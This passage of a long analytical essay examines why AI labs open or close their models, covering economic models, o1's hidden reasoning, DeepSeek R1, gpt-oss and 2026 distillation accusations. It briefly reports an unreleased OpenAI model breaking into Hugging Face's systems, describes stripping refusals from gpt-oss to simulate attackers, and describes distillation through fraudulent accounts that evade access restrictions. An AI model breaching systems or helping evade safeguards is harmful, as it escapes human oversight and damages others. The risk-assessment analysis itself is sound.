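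*cQ*₁² / (1 + η₁).

More openness therefore makes adaptation cheaper and increases use. In the second period the deployer can stay or switch, and its costs are

- staying: *cQ*₂² / [(1 + *kQ*₁)(1 + η₂)]
- switching: *cQ*₂² / [(1 + η₁)(1 + η̃₂)]

where η₂ and η̃₂ are the openness of the incumbent and the rival in that period. The term *kQ*₁ is the benefit of experience: a deployer who has used the incumbent's model a lot can adapt its next version more cheaply. The η₁ in the switching cost is the leak, because tools and documents that the incumbent published also help the deployer adapt the rival's model. In the second period both developers charge the low fee and open fully, so the deployer stays if

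*kQ*₁ ≥ η₁.

Xu and colleagues describe three sensible strategies for the incumbent: Harvest, Defend and Dominate. In Harvest, it opens its model fully, charges a high fee and lets the customer leave. In Defend, it keeps the fee high but limits openness so that the customer stays. In Dominate, it cuts the fee, and the extra use builds enough experience to keep the customer even if the model is fairly open. As experience becomes more valuable, the best strategy can shift from Harvest to Defend to Dominate, so openness falls and then rises.

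The first three rows of the table use the numbers from one of the paper's illustrations, which caps openness at 1.5. The last two rows are a further calculation that strengthens the leak by replacing η₁ in the switching cost with *s*η₁.

| Value of experience, *k* | Strength of leak, *s* | Best strategy | Fee | Openness | Incumbent's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 7.81 |
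| 0.20 | 1 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 7.92 |
| 0.25 | 1 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.29 | 9.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.26 | 7.87 |
| 0.25 | 2 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 7.81 |

In the theoretical model, if cheaper imitation means that rivals gain more from whatever a lab publishes, the incumbent at first discloses less to keep its customer. If rivals' gains from disclosure grow further, keeping the customer costs more than it is worth, so the incumbent discloses everything and earns what it can. The model cannot show what happens when rivals catch up faster without help from disclosure, because it assumes that a rival of equal ability always arrives.

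Xu and colleagues also find that a law requiring full openness can backfire. An incumbent that had charged little to win a customer's loyalty raises its fee, and the customer then adapts the model less. The harm can disappear if the customer's experience carries over to other companies' models.

Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, leave out the rival altogether. Their players are a generalist, who has already built a general-purpose model, and a specialist, who improves it for one field. A regulator sets a threshold of openness and fines the generalist for falling below it. The generalist picks an openness ω between 0 and 1, and its profit is

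[εω + δ(1 − ω)]α₁ − α₀ω − *c*α₁(1 − ω) − fine.

Here α₀ is the quality of the model at release and α₁ its quality after the specialist's work. The generalist earns a share δ of the revenue by selling access to a closed model, or a reputational gain ε by opening it. Hosting the model costs the generalist *c* per unit of quality, which it avoids by letting others run the model. The specialist improves an open model more than a closed one, because closed models are expensive to adapt.

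Qiu and colleagues' main result is that better models stay closed. A weak model needs the specialist's improvements to attract customers, so its maker partly opens it, whereas a strong model earns enough without them. This fits the market of 2023 and 2024, when Google sold its best models and gave away smaller ones. But the result comes partly from the assumption, represented by the term α₀ω, that releasing a good model costs more than releasing a poor one. Qiu and colleagues justify this by the cost of documentation and of managing safety risks.

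Cheaper imitation would enter Qiu and colleagues' model through δ. If rivals sell something similar, the generalist can claim less of the revenue from a closed model, so it loses less by opening the model and a smaller fine is enough to persuade it to do so. Qiu and colleagues leave competition among several developers to future work.

Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, at the University of Florida, fit a model to data. They cover 95 open-weight models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and OpenAI, from July 2023 to October 2025. They score each model's openness from 0 to 1 by averaging six components, such as the licence and the disclosure of training data, and count the developers who build on it each month on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. In their theory an owner opens a model further until the cost of a little more openness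 equals its benefits:

κ*O* = φ*X*₁ + ν*X*₂.

*O* is openness, and κ is how fast its cost rises, including the cost of helping imitators. *X*₁ measures the adoption that openness brings now. *X*₂ measures the improvement in the owner's next model, which benefits from what outside developers learn. φ and ν are the values of *X*₁ and *X*₂ to the owner.

Jamison and Yu find that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of the cost, so owners must be counting on longer-term benefits. Having a hundred more outside developers is associated with a next model that scores about 0.05 higher on a quality scale from 0 to 1. For Meta, the estimated short-term value of openness is indistinguishable from zero, which fits Zuckerberg's account. Openness brings fewer extra users to better models, and its estimated effect is negative for the few models that score above about 0.43.

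In this model, cheaper imitation raises κ. If κ rose by a third and the benefits stayed the same, openness would fall by a quarter. Jamison and Yu also let the cost rise as an AI model gets close to the frontier, but they estimate that extra cost at about zero and attribute this to overlap with other terms.

The estimates provide little evidence about releasing weights, because all 95 models already had public weights and differed in openness only through their licences, data and documentation. To estimate the cost of openness, Jamison and Yu had to assume a value of 2.5 for φ, but their next step estimated it at 0.03. Repeating the two steps to try to make the values agree did not give a stable answer. A different assumption could substantially change the split between short-term and long-term benefits.

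### o1 and the hidden reasoning

None of the three models includes a rival who learns from an AI model's outputs, which became a concern for OpenAI in 2024. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its reasoning models, which it had trained to work through a problem at length before answering. These models did much better than its earlier ones at mathematics, programming and science. OpenAI showed users a summary of the reasoning trace but hid the trace itself, although API customers paid for every hidden token.

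In *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, OpenAI named three considerations behind its decision to hide the model's reasoning traces: user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the traces. It hoped to check them for signs that a model was planning to manipulate its user. This requires letting the model write its thoughts freely, so OpenAI could not train the traces to be polite and compliant, and it did not want to show users untrained ones. The company admitted that hiding the traces had disadvantages. Simon Willison, the developer quoted earlier on GPT-2, objected that he could no longer see how a model had reached its answer, and took "competitive advantage" to mean stopping other developers from training on the traces.

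Monitoring does not fully explain the decision. A lab can leave its model's reasoning traces untrained and still show them to customers who accept the risk, and DeepSeek displayed R1's traces a few months later. OpenAI also enforced the secrecy strictly, as a company protecting a trade secret would. Ars Technica reported in September 2024 that OpenAI had emailed some users who tried to make o1 reveal its reasoning and threatened to cut off their access.

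o1 is a good example of falling replication costs leading to more secrecy. OpenAI had let customers read every word that GPT-4 wrote, when rivals had poor base models and gained mostly style from its answers. By September 2024 anyone could download Llama 3.1, and a rival starting from a base model of that quality had much more use for worked solutions. Showing the traces would have shortened the imitation lag by more than before, while the benefit to customers was about the same. The reasoning traces were also the new part of o1. They revealed how the model checked its work and abandoned bad approaches, which a final answer does not show.

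*s1* (2025) soon showed that this worry was reasonable. Muennighoff and colleagues used 1,000 questions, with reasoning traces from a Google model that displayed them, to train an open Alibaba model with 32 billion weights. The training took about seven chip-hours. The trained model beat o1-preview on two tests of competition mathematics but trailed it on graduate-level science questions.

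## 2025: DeepSeek, OpenAI's return to open weights, and the argument that others already have it

Hiding o1's reasoning traces did not preserve OpenAI's lead for long. On 20 January 2025, just over four months after o1-preview, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of a reasoning model called R1 and a paper explaining how to train it. R1 beat the full version of o1 on mathematics tests and trailed it on graduate-level science. Less than seven months later, OpenAI released the weights of a language model for the first time since GPT-2.

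### What DeepSeek published

R1 is built on DeepSeek-V3, whose weights DeepSeek had released in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, because it sends each token to a few of its many specialised sub-networks. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains the architecture in detail, including how the company trained in low-precision arithmetic and kept 2,048 chips busy while they exchanged data, but describes the training text only as 14.8 trillion high-quality and diverse tokens.

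For R1, the company published the training recipe that OpenAI had kept secret. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started with a version called R1-Zero, which learned to reason by trial and error. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program checked whether each was correct and in the required format. If *r*ᵢ is the reward for answer *i*, its advantage is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of *r*) / (standard deviation of *r*),

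where the mean and standard deviation are taken over the 16 answers. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Suppose all 16 answers follow the format and four are correct. Each correct answer then gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

During this training, R1-Zero's score on the AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its answers also grew longer, and it began to check its own work, although this training included no worked solutions. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so for R1 the team added a few thousand readable examples. The team also added further rounds of training for general helpfulness and safety.

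Hiding reasoning traces protects a lab against distillation, but not against a rival that independently discovers how to train a reasoning model by rewarding correct answers. OpenAI reportedly suspected that DeepSeek had used the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the referees of the paper's journal version that R1 had not copied reasoning examples from those models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. It acknowledged that V3's web data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, could not be certain that the denial was true, but thought other labs' replications showed that the recipe worked well enough without OpenAI's examples. American officials made broader accusations of distillation against Chinese companies in 2026.

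DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, modify and sell the model. It also invited people to distil R1, while OpenAI's terms forbade distilling its models. DeepSeek had first released V3 under its own licence, which allowed commercial use but banned some purposes. It kept the training data for both models private.

### What the cost figures cover

Many people took DeepSeek's low reported costs as the price of building a frontier model. In both papers, the company calculated them by multiplying the hours its Nvidia H800 chips spent on training by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

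| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: learning to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: later training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating example answers for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

The V3 training cost of $5.576 million was public from the start, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that it leaves out earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek first gave a figure for R1, $294,000, in the version of the paper that Nature published in September 2025. That figure covers only the stages after pre-training and is 5 percent of the two figures combined. Scientific American summarised the study as showing how DeepSeek made the model "for $300,000", although the article itself adds about $6 million for the base model.

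Neither figure includes salaries, data or unsuccessful experiments. For example, the $294,000 excludes the runs in which DeepSeek tested R1's recipe on a model with 30 billion weights before scaling it up. Under Mansfield's definition, which counts everything up to launch, the cost of V3 and R1 would be much higher than $5.9 million. The figures do give a fair idea of what a rival with DeepSeek's knowledge would pay to repeat the successful runs. DeepSeek gave rivals much of that knowledge by publishing its methods.

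### Reasoning for the price of a meal

Within days of R1's release, researchers announced reasoning models that had cost them less than a laptop. In a project called TinyZero, Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, and colleagues tried R1-Zero's method on a game in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. They trained an Alibaba Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights for under $30, and it learned to try combinations, check them and try again. It learned this only for one game, so the project reproduced the learning process but not R1's general ability.

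Another Berkeley group released Sky-T1, a response to o1, ten days before R1. The group trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an Alibaba model with 32 billion weights, on 17,000 examples from Alibaba's reasoning model, QwQ, for under $450. The s1 model described earlier, by Muennighoff and colleagues, started from the same Qwen2.5 model and used only 1,000 examples from Google's Gemini. Its 26 minutes of training on 16 H100 chips would cost about $21 at the $3 per chip-hour used earlier.

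| Model | Examples used for reasoning | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | none | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| Sky-T1 | 17,000 | 43.3% | 82.4% | 56.8% |
| s1 | 1,000 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| o1-preview | not public | 44.6% | 85.5% | 73.3% |
| o1 | not public | 74.4% | 94.8% | 77.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | well over 800,000 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |

Most of s1's ability came from the model it started with. Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5 family on up to 18 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb used for GPT-2, which counts six operations per weight per token, training a 32-billion-weight model on that many tokens would take about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. At the price of Karpathy's January 2026 run, that would cost about $6 million. The $21 spent on s1 paid for a large improvement to a model that Alibaba had given away.

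The $21 also excludes the s1 team's work in collecting 59,000 questions, having Gemini answer them all, and filtering them down to the 1,000 it used. Choosing 1,000 at random gave much worse results. The figure also excludes what Google paid to build Gemini.

s1 improved unevenly, as the ChatGPT imitators of 2023 had. It beat o1-preview on the AIME, which has only 30 questions, partly because the team made it reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. Short training on worked solutions seems to help a model use what it knows but to add little knowledge, which would explain why s1 still trailed on science.

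These projects show that the step OpenAI had kept secret in 2024 was cheap for anyone with a good base model, though not that a frontier model costs a few hundred dollars. R1 made the step cheaper still. Muennighoff and colleagues later replaced Gemini's traces with R1's in a version called s1.1, as *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes, and reported better results. Nobody can withdraw R1, whereas Google could stop showing Gemini's traces at any time.

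### What DeepSeek gained

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr why the company was open in July 2024, before either model existed. He said that secrecy gives only temporary protection when a technology is changing quickly, and that even OpenAI could not stop others from catching up. He thought DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its team and what it had learned, so the company lost nothing by publishing. He added that engineers took pride in seeing others follow their work.

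Liang argues that secrecy gains a lab little when rivals can soon copy its work, and that publishing mainly helps with hiring. He said this before R1's success, so he was not inventing a reason afterwards. But a founder recruiting engineers has an incentive to say that the work matters more than the money.

The disclosure rule set out earlier gives a similar answer. DeepSeek had money from High-Flyer, the hedge fund Liang also ran, and few customers compared with OpenAI. The value of a month's lead, *m*, was therefore small, while the gain from being noticed, *B*, was large. By September 2025, R1 had 10.9 million downloads on Hugging Face, more than any other open-weight model on the site. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that almost all work on reinforcement learning for language models that year might have drawn on R1 in some way.

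Open weights also solved a problem of trust, because a Western company that did not want to send its data to servers in China could run R1 on its own machines. The price helped too, since Epoch AI judged that R1 rivalled o1 at about a thirtieth of the cost. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture by a researcher who builds open models, lists more general reasons why people support them, including scientific progress and fear of concentrated power. Its commercial reason is that large companies want whatever complements their own products to be cheap. That fits Meta, which sells advertising, much better than it fits DeepSeek.

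### How investors reacted

On 27 January 2025, a week after R1's release, Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value, a one-day record. Investors apparently feared that cheaper training would reduce demand for its chips. This single fall is weak evidence about the effect of openness, because R1 was also cheap and Chinese. Björkegren looked for a wider pattern by comparing American bond yields around 47 model releases between late 2022 and August 2025, 23 open-weight and 24 closed.

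A bond's yield is the annual return investors get by holding it to the end of its term. In theory, long-term yields should rise if people expect faster growth, because they then have less reason to save, or if they think a catastrophe is more likely. An earlier study by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi had found, somewhat surprisingly, that yields fell around major model releases, nearly all of them closed.

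Björkegren's main equation splits each day's change in yield, Δ*y*, into the usual daily drift and the effects of nearby releases:

Δ*y*ₜ = μ + Σ α*ₛ* (open releases) + Σ β*ₛ* (closed releases) + error.

μ is the drift, and α*ₛ* and β*ₛ* are the average extra changes *s* trading days after an open or a closed release, with *s* running from −15 to 15. A day within 15 trading days of several releases has a term for each. The sum of the α's is the total extra change around an open release, and the sum of the β's is the total around a closed one.

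The yield on 30-year American government bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones. When Björkegren pooled the two kinds, the effect was close to zero. The difference between closed and open releases was statistically significant at the 1 percent level, but the rise around open releases alone was only borderline significant. Corporate bond yields moved similarly. Yields on inflation-protected bonds moved in the same directions by roughly half as much, so part of the difference reflects expected inflation.

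The gap remained when Björkegren dropped individual releases, changed the length of the window and compared the results with those for randomly chosen dates. It did not depend on how capable a model was, how far it trailed the frontier or whether a Chinese company had made it. But 47 events in under three years are few enough that the pattern could be a coincidence. Labs also choose their release dates, and if they tend to release open models when yields are rising for other reasons, the method would wrongly attribute the rise to the models.

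Even if the effect is real, its cause is unclear. Open models let many more companies build their own AI systems, and borrowing to do so would push yields up. Investors might also expect open models to bring more growth, or more danger. The effect on a lab's own profits would be more relevant to its decision whether to publish. Shares in the big American technology companies did worse around open releases than closed ones in 2023 and 2024, but the differences were mostly too noisy to trust.

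### From Altman's remarks to gpt-oss

Altman made his "wrong side of history" remark in a Reddit question-and-answer session on 31 January 2025, eleven days after R1's release. He added that some colleagues disagreed and that a new open-source strategy was not the company's top priority. He expected OpenAI to keep its lead, but a smaller one than in previous years.

In the same session, OpenAI's chief product officer, Kevin Weil, said the company would show users more of its models' reasoning, but warned that showing all of it would help competitors distil the models. Within a week OpenAI began to show longer summaries but still hid the traces themselves. DeepSeek's openness had made hidden traces more annoying to customers but had not removed the threat of copying, so OpenAI disclosed only a little more.

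On 31 March Altman announced that OpenAI would release an open-weight reasoning model in the coming months. After two postponements, the company released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on 5 August under Apache 2.0, another permissive licence. OpenAI stored most of gpt-oss-120b's 117 billion weights at just over four bits each, so that the model fits on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The larger model uses only 5.1 billion of those weights for each token, which reduces the computation needed. The smaller model runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory.

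OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) describes the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as nearly equal to o4-mini, a small paid reasoning model released less than four months earlier. Gpt-oss-120b matched or beat o4-mini on competition programming and general problem-solving, and beat it on competition mathematics and health questions. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also records where the larger model fell short.

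| Measure | gpt-oss-120b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge in 14 languages, correct | 81.3% | 85.2% |
| Short factual questions, correct | 16.8% | 23.4% |
| Questions about public figures, wrong answers | 49.1% | 36.1% |
| Keeps the developer's hidden instructions secret | 83.2% | 99.3% |
| Resists a user's attempts to override the developer | 78.0% | 91.7% |

OpenAI attributed the factual errors to the model's size, since smaller models know less. OpenAI's strongest reasoning model on sale at the time, o3, scored 88.8 percent on the multilingual test.

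OpenAI did not release the training data or its reinforcement learning software, and described the post-training only as similar to that of its reasoning models. The open models handle only text, and OpenAI recommended its paid API for images or built-in tools. On 7 August, two days after the release, it launched GPT-5. Customers still had to pay for OpenAI's best model, and the open models competed mostly with a product that GPT-5 was replacing.

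OpenAI published the complete reasoning traces of its open models. As with o1, it had not used training to shape what the traces contained, and it hoped outside researchers would use them to study how to monitor a model's reasoning. In 2024 OpenAI had treated such traces as unfit to show to users. With gpt-oss it left that problem to developers, telling them to filter the traces before displaying them. OpenAI also had less to lose commercially by showing the traces, because anyone could already read R1's.

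OpenAI's release of gpt-oss is the clearest case so far of a leading lab opening its weights as rivals caught up. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot had already released strong reasoning or general models, so keeping weights of similar capability secret protected very little. OpenAI also wanted to reach organisations that could not send data outside their own systems, and its announcement stressed the value of open models made in the United States. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan had called for American open models in July 2025, though Altman had announced the planned release four months before that.

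Training costs do not explain why OpenAI waited until 2025 to release open weights again. The larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million Nvidia H100 chip-hours to train, which would cost about $4.2 million at the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed. OpenAI could have afforded that at any time in the previous two years.

### The marginal-risk argument

OpenAI had refused to release GPT-3's weights partly because it could not take them back if people misused them. It justified releasing gpt-oss with a different way of measuring danger, which researchers had set out the year before.

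In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that the danger of an open model should be judged by its *marginal risk*, meaning the expected harm that its release adds to what already exists. A model that explains how to write a fraudulent email adds little risk if criminals can already write one, or can get the same help from a closed model or a search engine.

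Their method for estimating it has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Estimate the existing risk without open models.
3. List the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models make the threat worse, compared with both closed models and older tools.
5. Ask how easily society can defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

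Most earlier studies of misuse had skipped some of these steps. Several papers on biological weapons, for example, had shown that a model could supply dangerous-sounding information but had not checked whether an internet search would do as well. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be low for finding software flaws automatically, because defenders can use the same tools. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image generators had made these much easier to produce and few defences worked.

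They also accepted that the developer of an open-weight model can neither monitor how people use it nor withdraw access. They argued that this matters only to the extent that it leads to additional harm, which someone has to show. They weighed any such harm against the benefits of openness, such as independent research and less dependence on a few companies.

The American government reached a similar position in July 2024. President Biden had asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, whether the government should restrict the release of powerful models' weights. The NTIA's report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence, test models and prepare to act if the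 risks grew. The NTIA also used marginal risk as its standard, but cautioned that the existence of one unsafe system does not make it wise to release another.

Under this argument, the danger of a release depends on how quickly rivals can match it. If they will soon give away an equivalent, a lab's own release mostly changes who gets the credit. Faster imitation therefore weakens the safety case for secrecy as well as the commercial one.

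### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Earlier developers had mostly tested whether the model they released refused dangerous requests. Such tests reveal little about the risks of open weights, because anyone with some skill can train the refusals away. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore removed the refusals from gpt-oss-120b and used OpenAI's best techniques to train it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They were simulating a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch.

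OpenAI compared the result with two kinds of baseline, one of which was its own o3 with refusals removed. It had judged o3 to be below "High", the level in its Preparedness Framework at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat. The attacker's version of gpt-oss did worse than o3 overall, so OpenAI concluded that it was also below High.

The other baseline was the open-weight models already available to download. On biology tests, the trained gpt-oss was within the margin of error of the best of these models or slightly ahead. On outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than a DeepSeek R1 model with web access. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount to the biological capability that was freely available, without substantially advancing it.

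OpenAI gave the rival models no comparable training. An attacker could presumably improve those models too, so the comparison errs on the side of overstating the gap. Outside reviewers made 22 recommendations about the method, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 marked most urgent.

Both tests gave the same result, so we cannot tell from this episode which one OpenAI would have followed if the results had differed. OpenAI had already classed ChatGPT Agent, a paid product, as High for biology that summer. If a rival had published weights at that level, the marginal test would have favoured releasing an equivalent model, but the fixed limit would have counted against it.

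### When a rival lowers its guard

In April 2025, OpenAI had addressed a related situation in its Preparedness Framework, its main document on severe risks. If another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements", it wrote. Before doing so, it would confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

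The clause applies marginal reasoning to safeguards on all OpenAI's models, open or closed. If a dangerous ability is already freely available, strict controls on a paid model prevent little harm and drive customers to the rival offering it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had a similar provision, which let the company lower its required safeguards if a competitor's conduct made Anthropic's own contribution to the risk small. Anthropic promised that it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government for regulation.

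Critics of OpenAI's update singled out the clause, according to Fortune (2025). One problem is that the company that benefits from the adjustment also judges whether the conditions are met. The requirement to stay safer than the rival is also weak, because if every lab adopted the same clause, each could in turn lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful competitor.

The wording may change. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The immediate causes were that one unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face's systems and another might have reached the framework's critical threshold for cybersecurity.

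### Does "others already have it" hold up?

Comparing each release only with what is already available allows the total risk to climb in small steps. Suppose each release adds 2 percent to the expected harm, which every lab considers acceptable. Ten releases then add 22 percent. No lab has done anything it would call significant, because the sum of the small differences,

(*H*₁ − *H*₀) + (*H*₂ − *H*₁) + … + (*H*₁₀ − *H*₉) = *H*₁₀ − *H*₀,

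appears in nobody's assessment. The baseline moved even during OpenAI's tests. OpenAI began by comparing gpt-oss mainly with a DeepSeek model, and added Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot's Kimi K2 when they came out partway through. The new models made gpt-oss look less significant, and gpt-oss then joined the baseline for whoever came next.

A defender of marginal risk can reply that this criticism applies to the industry and doesn't help one lab decide what to do, since total risk hardly changes if that lab holds back while others release. A fixed limit, which OpenAI used for gpt-oss, is a better answer because it stops the rise in risk at a chosen level whatever rivals have released. A clause that lets a company relax its safeguards after a rival's release weakens that protection, because rivals can then raise the limit.

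The argument also treats a capability that rivals will soon have as one they already have. A few months can matter if defenders use them, for example, to find flaws in widely used software with a closed model and fix them before attackers get an equivalent. Suppose defenders need *D* months to prepare after a new capability first appears, an open model with the same capability arrives after *L* months, and misuse causes harm *h* for each month that attackers have the capability before defenders are ready. If the leader keeps its weights private, the harm is *h* × (*D* − *L*), or zero if *L* is longer than *D*. If the leader releases them at once, the harm is *h* × *D*. The release therefore adds *h* times the shorter of *D* and *L*. The table uses invented numbers, with *D* at six months.

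| Lag before rivals release an equivalent | Harm if the leader waits | Harm if the leader releases at once | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 0 | 6*h* | 6*h* |
| 4 months | 2*h* | 6*h* | 4*h* |
| 1 month | 5*h* | 6*h* | 1*h* |

As the lag shrinks, the leader's release adds less harm, while the harm that would occur without it grows. A low marginal risk can therefore be a sign that the world has become more dangerous, and it does not show whether the total risk is acceptable.

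The actual lags, such as the six to seven months in cyber capabilities, are in the range where this matters. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, could build working attacks from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, for about $1,000 each. Defenders who get such abilities first can deliver fixes sooner after publishing them, but only if they know how long their lead will last.

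Advocates of openness reply that defenders such as small software projects and hospitals may depend on cheap open models to protect themselves, and a delay leaves them without those models. They also point out that attackers can sometimes trick closed models into helping. Both replies are stronger for software, where the same tool can find and fix a flaw, than for biology, where developing a new vaccine takes far longer than six months.

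Released weights are also permanent, and a test on the day of release cannot measure what people will later do with the model, as the cheap reasoning models showed. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024, and its 32-billion-weight version solved about a quarter of the AIME's problems. Four months later, 26 minutes of further training raised that to more than half. The training used traces from a kind of model that hardly existed when Alibaba released the weights. Wallace and colleagues reduced this problem by training gpt-oss with the best methods OpenAI had in 2025, but they could not use methods developed later.

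The usual reply is that newer open models soon overtake old ones, so an attacker in 2027 would have no reason to improve a model from 2025. This is probably true as long as someone keeps releasing better ones. If governments or labs ended these releases, the last open models would remain the best available to attackers, and their developers' early tests would matter much more.

OpenAI acted on this concern to a limited extent. In July 2025, Altman postponed gpt-oss for a second time, a week before its planned release, so that staff could run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. He explained that weights can't be pulled back once released. The company released the model 25 days later.

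## 2026: distillation accusations, Kimi K3 and Meta's reversal on weights

When OpenAI released gpt-oss in 2025, mostly Chinese rivals were already giving away comparable models. In 2026 the American labs turned to how those rivals had caught up. According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China in February that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs. Anthropic published a longer and more detailed accusation the same month.

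### Anthropic's accusations

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic does not sell access in China, so the developers went through resellers. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. They mostly targeted Claude's skill at coding, using software tools and working through long tasks.

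DeepSeek's use was small but varied. It had Claude grade answers, which could supply the reward in reinforcement learning, and write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer. Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. OpenAI had begun hiding its reasoning traces with o1, and the attempts by DeepSeek and Moonshot suggest that hiding traces makes copying harder but doesn't prevent it. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

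Anthropic said it had linked the accounts to the three companies with high confidence, using IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other firms. Outsiders cannot check most of this evidence. Anthropic also had a policy interest in the findings, which it used to argue for keeping advanced chips out of China. It is well placed to count its own traffic, but it cannot see how much the answers improved the models the companies then trained.

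Anthropic reported a larger case on 10 June, when it wrote to two senators that people affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen lab had held more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). That is about 640,000 exchanges a day but only 26 per account, which would not stand out from a busy customer's ordinary use. Detection therefore depends on noticing that thousands of accounts are sending similar prompts.

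Anthropic described its countermeasures only in general terms. It had built software to spot coordinated accounts and prompts that draw out reasoning, and it shared warning signs with other labs and cloud companies. It tightened checks on accounts for students, researchers and startups, the types that copiers abused most often. It was also working on changes that would make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers. This is difficult because a clear explanation of how to fix a program is useful both to a programmer and as training data for a student model.

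Google had already hidden the reasoning traces of its Gemini models, which were visible when the s1 team collected them. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published on Interconnects, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, says he thinks fear of distillation was the likely reason. If so, cheap copying has led both OpenAI and Google to show paying customers less.

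The American government sided with the labs but at first had no clear legal tool. A White House memo in April accused China of industrial-scale campaigns to copy American models. Osmonbekov (2026) noted in June that export controls did not cover distillation, which involves no shipment of chips or theft of files. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, doubted that distilled models would keep their abilities over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

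### How much distillation matters

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in July that distillation lets Chinese labs build much better models than their chips would otherwise allow. He said it could bring them "within a few months" of the frontier, but not past the American labs. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued an advisory naming six Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax. It listed the American models that each had targeted since late 2024, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies described the campaigns as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, CyberScoop reported. China dismissed the claims the next day, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

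The amount of text gives some idea of what the buyers could have gained. Lambert guessed in February that each exchange held 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. The table applies his range to all four companies and prices the tokens at $10 per million, as in the earlier hypothetical example.

| Company | Exchanges | Tokens | Cost at $10 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 billion | $15,000–$38,000 |
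| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | $340,000–$850,000 |
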